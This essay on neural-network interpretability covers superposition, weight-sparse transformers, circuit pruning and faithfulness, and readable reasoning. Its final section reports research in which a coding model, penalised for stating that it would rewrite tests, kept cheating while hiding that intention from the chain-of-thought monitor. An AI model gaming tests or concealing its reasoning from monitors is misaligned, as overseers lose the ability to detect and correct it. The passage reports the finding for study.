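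Researchers can easily make that mistake when they interpret failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* labels one common type of failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". The label sounds like a description of fractured understanding, but OpenAI later traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the harness, so some of the earlier models' failures may have been failures of memory too.

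Astra's notes are more informative than its scores. It recorded games in its own compact notation, listing each object's position, each control's effect and the moves still to come. In a separate test, it used a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code. It built a maze solver, extended it to handle moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Marcus's first reaction, quoted in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that such symbolic world models were "extraordinarily vindicating". He added that the key question is how robust the ability is.

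The notation is symbolic in Freeborn's sense, since people can read and correct it, and no engineer wrote it. To test whether Astra relies on it, researchers could edit a note, as Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal board. If they changed the recorded effect of a control and the next moves followed the altered rule, the notes would be part of the model Astra uses to play. ARC Prize couldn't run this test on the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, because it can't see that reasoning.

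## What does legibility cost, and does it change what the network understands?

People can read Astra's notes on its games, but not the network that writes them. Large networks are hard to read partly because of superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Superposition also seems to make networks better at prediction, so making a network readable may make it worse at prediction. There is much less evidence on whether a readable network would understand its subject differently.

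### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers with which to record three features of a text: whether it is French, whether it contains code and whether it is a recipe. It could give the first two features a number each and ignore recipes. With superposition, each feature instead gets its own direction, at 120 degrees to the other two:

French = (1, 0), code = (−0.5, 0.87), recipe = (−0.5, −0.87)

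The layer's activity is the sum of the directions for the features present. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Features present | Activity | Scores for French, code, recipe | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
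| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, two that occur together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. This trade-off is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in one text out of 20, two or more coincide in only about 0.7 percent of texts, whereas a layer that ignored recipes would be wrong about 5 percent of texts. But neither of the layer's two numbers can be interpreted by itself, since a first number of −0.5 could come from code or from a recipe.

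### Why superposition lowers the loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain why wider language models predict better. They trained a small network to compress many features into m numbers and then reconstruct the features. They controlled how much superposition the network used by changing the weight decay.

With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the features it left out occurred. This resembles Michaud's explanation of scaling laws, in which networks learn the most useful skills first. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss should fall as 1/m^0.2, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent.

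With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the errors came from overlaps between their directions. For ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

Three directions in two dimensions give 1/2, as in the example above. When there are far more directions than dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. In the experiments, this held for many distributions of feature frequencies.

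Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction.

If this account is right, removing superposition should either raise a network's loss or require a wider network. The small networks with more superposition had a lower loss at the same width. A language model may have 50,000 tokens to represent in only 5,000 dimensions. Giving every token its own dimension would make the layers ten times wider, with about 100 times as many weights, and more abstract features would need further dimensions.

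The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The small network only stores and retrieves features, while a language model also has to compute with them. A similar exponent could also have another cause. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge they have not solved their model mathematically, and they expect depth to matter more than width in models above 70 billion parameters.

### Training with most weights at zero

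In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured the downside of legibility more directly. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. This discourages superposition, because a neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others.

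After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. If they kept half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the result would be 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. They still calculated an update for every weight, so a connection at zero could return if its update was large enough. Training started with all the weights, and the number kept usually fell over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The researchers also limited how many units in each layer could be active at once, typically to a quarter.

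They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. They gave every node an on–off switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between parts of the network.
2. Switching a node off froze its activity at its average over the training text, so it no longer carried information about the input.
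3. They trained the switches, without changing the weights, to reduce the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. They kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary (dense) model with a similar loss on the training text. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average, whatever level of accuracy they required. When they removed a task's circuit and kept the rest of the sparse network, performance on that task collapsed.

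### How the network closes a string

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotes, but the closing quote has to match the opening one. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections that produces the matching closing quote.

It uses an attention head, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head compares a query from the current token with each earlier token's key, which helps determine how much weight that earlier token gets. Each earlier token also has a value, which is the information it passes on.

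1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quote. One writes to channel 985, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other writes to channel 460, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses channel 985 for its keys. The final token always has the same positive query, so the head gives most of its attention to the opening quote.
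3. The head uses channel 460 for its values, so it copies the type of quote to the final position.
4. A positive value there raises the probability of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single quote.

As a made-up example of the attention step, suppose the opening quote scores 5 and 20 other tokens each score 0. Attention is proportional to e^score, so the quote gets e^5/(e^5 + 20), or 88 percent, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for everything else, the head outputs 0.88 for a double quote and −0.88 for a single quote.

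The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel together have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses only nine of them to close strings. Only some of the nodes had a single clear meaning across the whole training text. Even a perfect explanation of how the model closes strings would therefore leave out some of what these parts do.

### The price in computation

Making a model sparser without changing its total size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider without adding nonzero weights improved both. A model can therefore become both more legible and more capable if its developers can afford to make it wider.

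Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this "a terrible cost".

This estimate includes the effects of other problems as well as the value of superposition. Many neurons in the sparse models end up doing nothing, and current chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion when it uses the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered weights. Better software might recover some of the difference. But Gao and colleagues argue that even on a chip built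 for them, sparse models couldn't match the efficiency of dense ones, because the chip would need extra wiring to route each weight separately.

It is also unclear whether small circuits can explain complicated behaviour. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's post announcing the study, *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the method would extend to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues accept that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that some abilities might have no simple description.

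One way to avoid the expense is to extract readable circuits from dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to close with the other kind of quote. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also look for circuits in dense models, but try to avoid training a second model. Dense models may also be more readable than people assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the activity of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with individual neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

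### When pruning invents a circuit

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. But Drori found that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use.

In one test, the pruned model had to continue phrases like "when Leo ran," with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No story would teach this arbitrary rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The natural version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

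Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. These rules disagree when both people have the same gender. In those cases the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits did follow the second rule, and a researcher who trusted one of them would wrongly conclude that the full model had learned this shortcut.

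Drori blames the pruning rather than weight sparsity. Switching off many nodes at once allows pruning to choose a set whose effects cancel out. One commenter on Drori's post suggests switching off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, which would make this harder. Drori also set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

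Gao and colleagues checked that removing their circuits damages performance. But they admit that the circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node's activity with values from other texts. Sparse models probably have simpler circuits, but the 16-fold figure needs confirmation with a better pruning method.

### Reading one weight at a time

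Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by studying single weights on ordinary text, without choosing a task:

1. They set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. They show these passages to a language model, which writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".
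3. On new text, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. This has to undo at least 75 percent of the damage.
4. They then restore it only where the rule doesn't apply. This may undo at most 25 percent.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, while restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009. The rule accounts for 90 percent of the increase, so the weight passes. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens doesn't count, because the weight would pass too easily.

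The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten separate samples of text.

| Model | Weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The order of the four models is more reliable than the percentages. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, while a conference abstract that seems to describe the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the results by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order.

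Even the best result leaves most of the nonzero weights unexplained. A successful rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. The rules mostly concern one word and its neighbours, and none tracks a state such as being inside an open string. For dense models, a single weight may be the wrong thing to study. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, reports that useful and harmful weights occur at every size, so researchers can't find the important circuits just by looking for large weights.

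### Does a readable network generalise better?

In theory, sparsity could improve understanding. Compression favours general rules only if something pushes the network towards a short description, and weight sparsity does this. If one weight in 1,000 remains, recording it takes about 27 bits (11 for its position and 16 for its value), compared with 16,000 bits for 1,000 dense weights.

But a dense model of the same ability needs far fewer weights. If the 100- to 1,000-fold difference in computation mostly reflects this difference in size, it would cancel much or all of this saving.

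Weight decay has also had mixed effects. It helped the modular-addition network find a general rule, but in experiments by Liu, Liu and Gore it reduced superposition and raised the loss. The results probably differ because modular addition has one short rule to find, while their artificial data consists of many independent features that no rule can summarise.

Sparse and dense language models seem to behave similarly. Gao and colleagues found that both have trouble with largely the same tokens. The correlation was about as strong as it is between two dense models with different random starting weights.

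The models even share a specific mistake. One sparse model has a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. In a made-up example with a threshold of 0.15, one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit can tell a simple list from a nested one. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, two opening brackets give only 0.05, and the model would close it with a single bracket.

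Sparsity helped Gao and colleagues find this failure but didn't prevent it. They predicted it from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that both kinds of model learned a rule that works only at ordinary lengths. In Freeborn's terms, the sparse model relied on a proxy, the density of brackets, instead of the depth of the list.

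One shared mistake isn't enough to show whether legibility changes what a network understands. That would require systematically comparing sparse and dense networks of equal loss under distribution shift, and none of these studies does so. The bracket test comes closest, but it covers only one task.

Such an experiment would need many training runs, because networks with the same design can generalise differently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a large set of transformers trained to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or the parentheses are properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. All the networks classified familiar kinds of string perfectly, but they differed from one another on strings that satisfy only the first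 rule. The study also found that some attention heads that appear to track nesting actually suppress the nesting rule. A component's apparent meaning can therefore mislead, much as a concept's name does when its score leaks other information.

Some of the tools needed to test this already exist. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies how sparsity and other choices affect claims about circuits. It uses transformers with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in Lean proofs, at five levels of sparsity from fully dense to 90 percent zeros. Researchers could match models like these on loss and then test them on unfamiliar kinds of theorem.

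### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models offer a form of legibility that is much easier to obtain, because they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that these steps already seem informative about behaviour such as deception, but that relying on them completely would be "brittle".

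Training can easily spoil this source of information. Suppose a programming model writes that it will pass the tests by rewriting them, and an automated grader penalises it for this. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and other OpenAI researchers found that when they put strong pressure on a model's chain of thought, the model learned to hide its intention and continued to cheat. For this reason, OpenAI keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training.

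The constraint in this case applies to the training process, and it takes away one of the ways developers can correct bad reasoning. It also doesn't guarantee that the written steps are complete or true. Claude, for instance, misdescribed how it had added two numbers. And training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to favour reasoning that people can follow. OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing.
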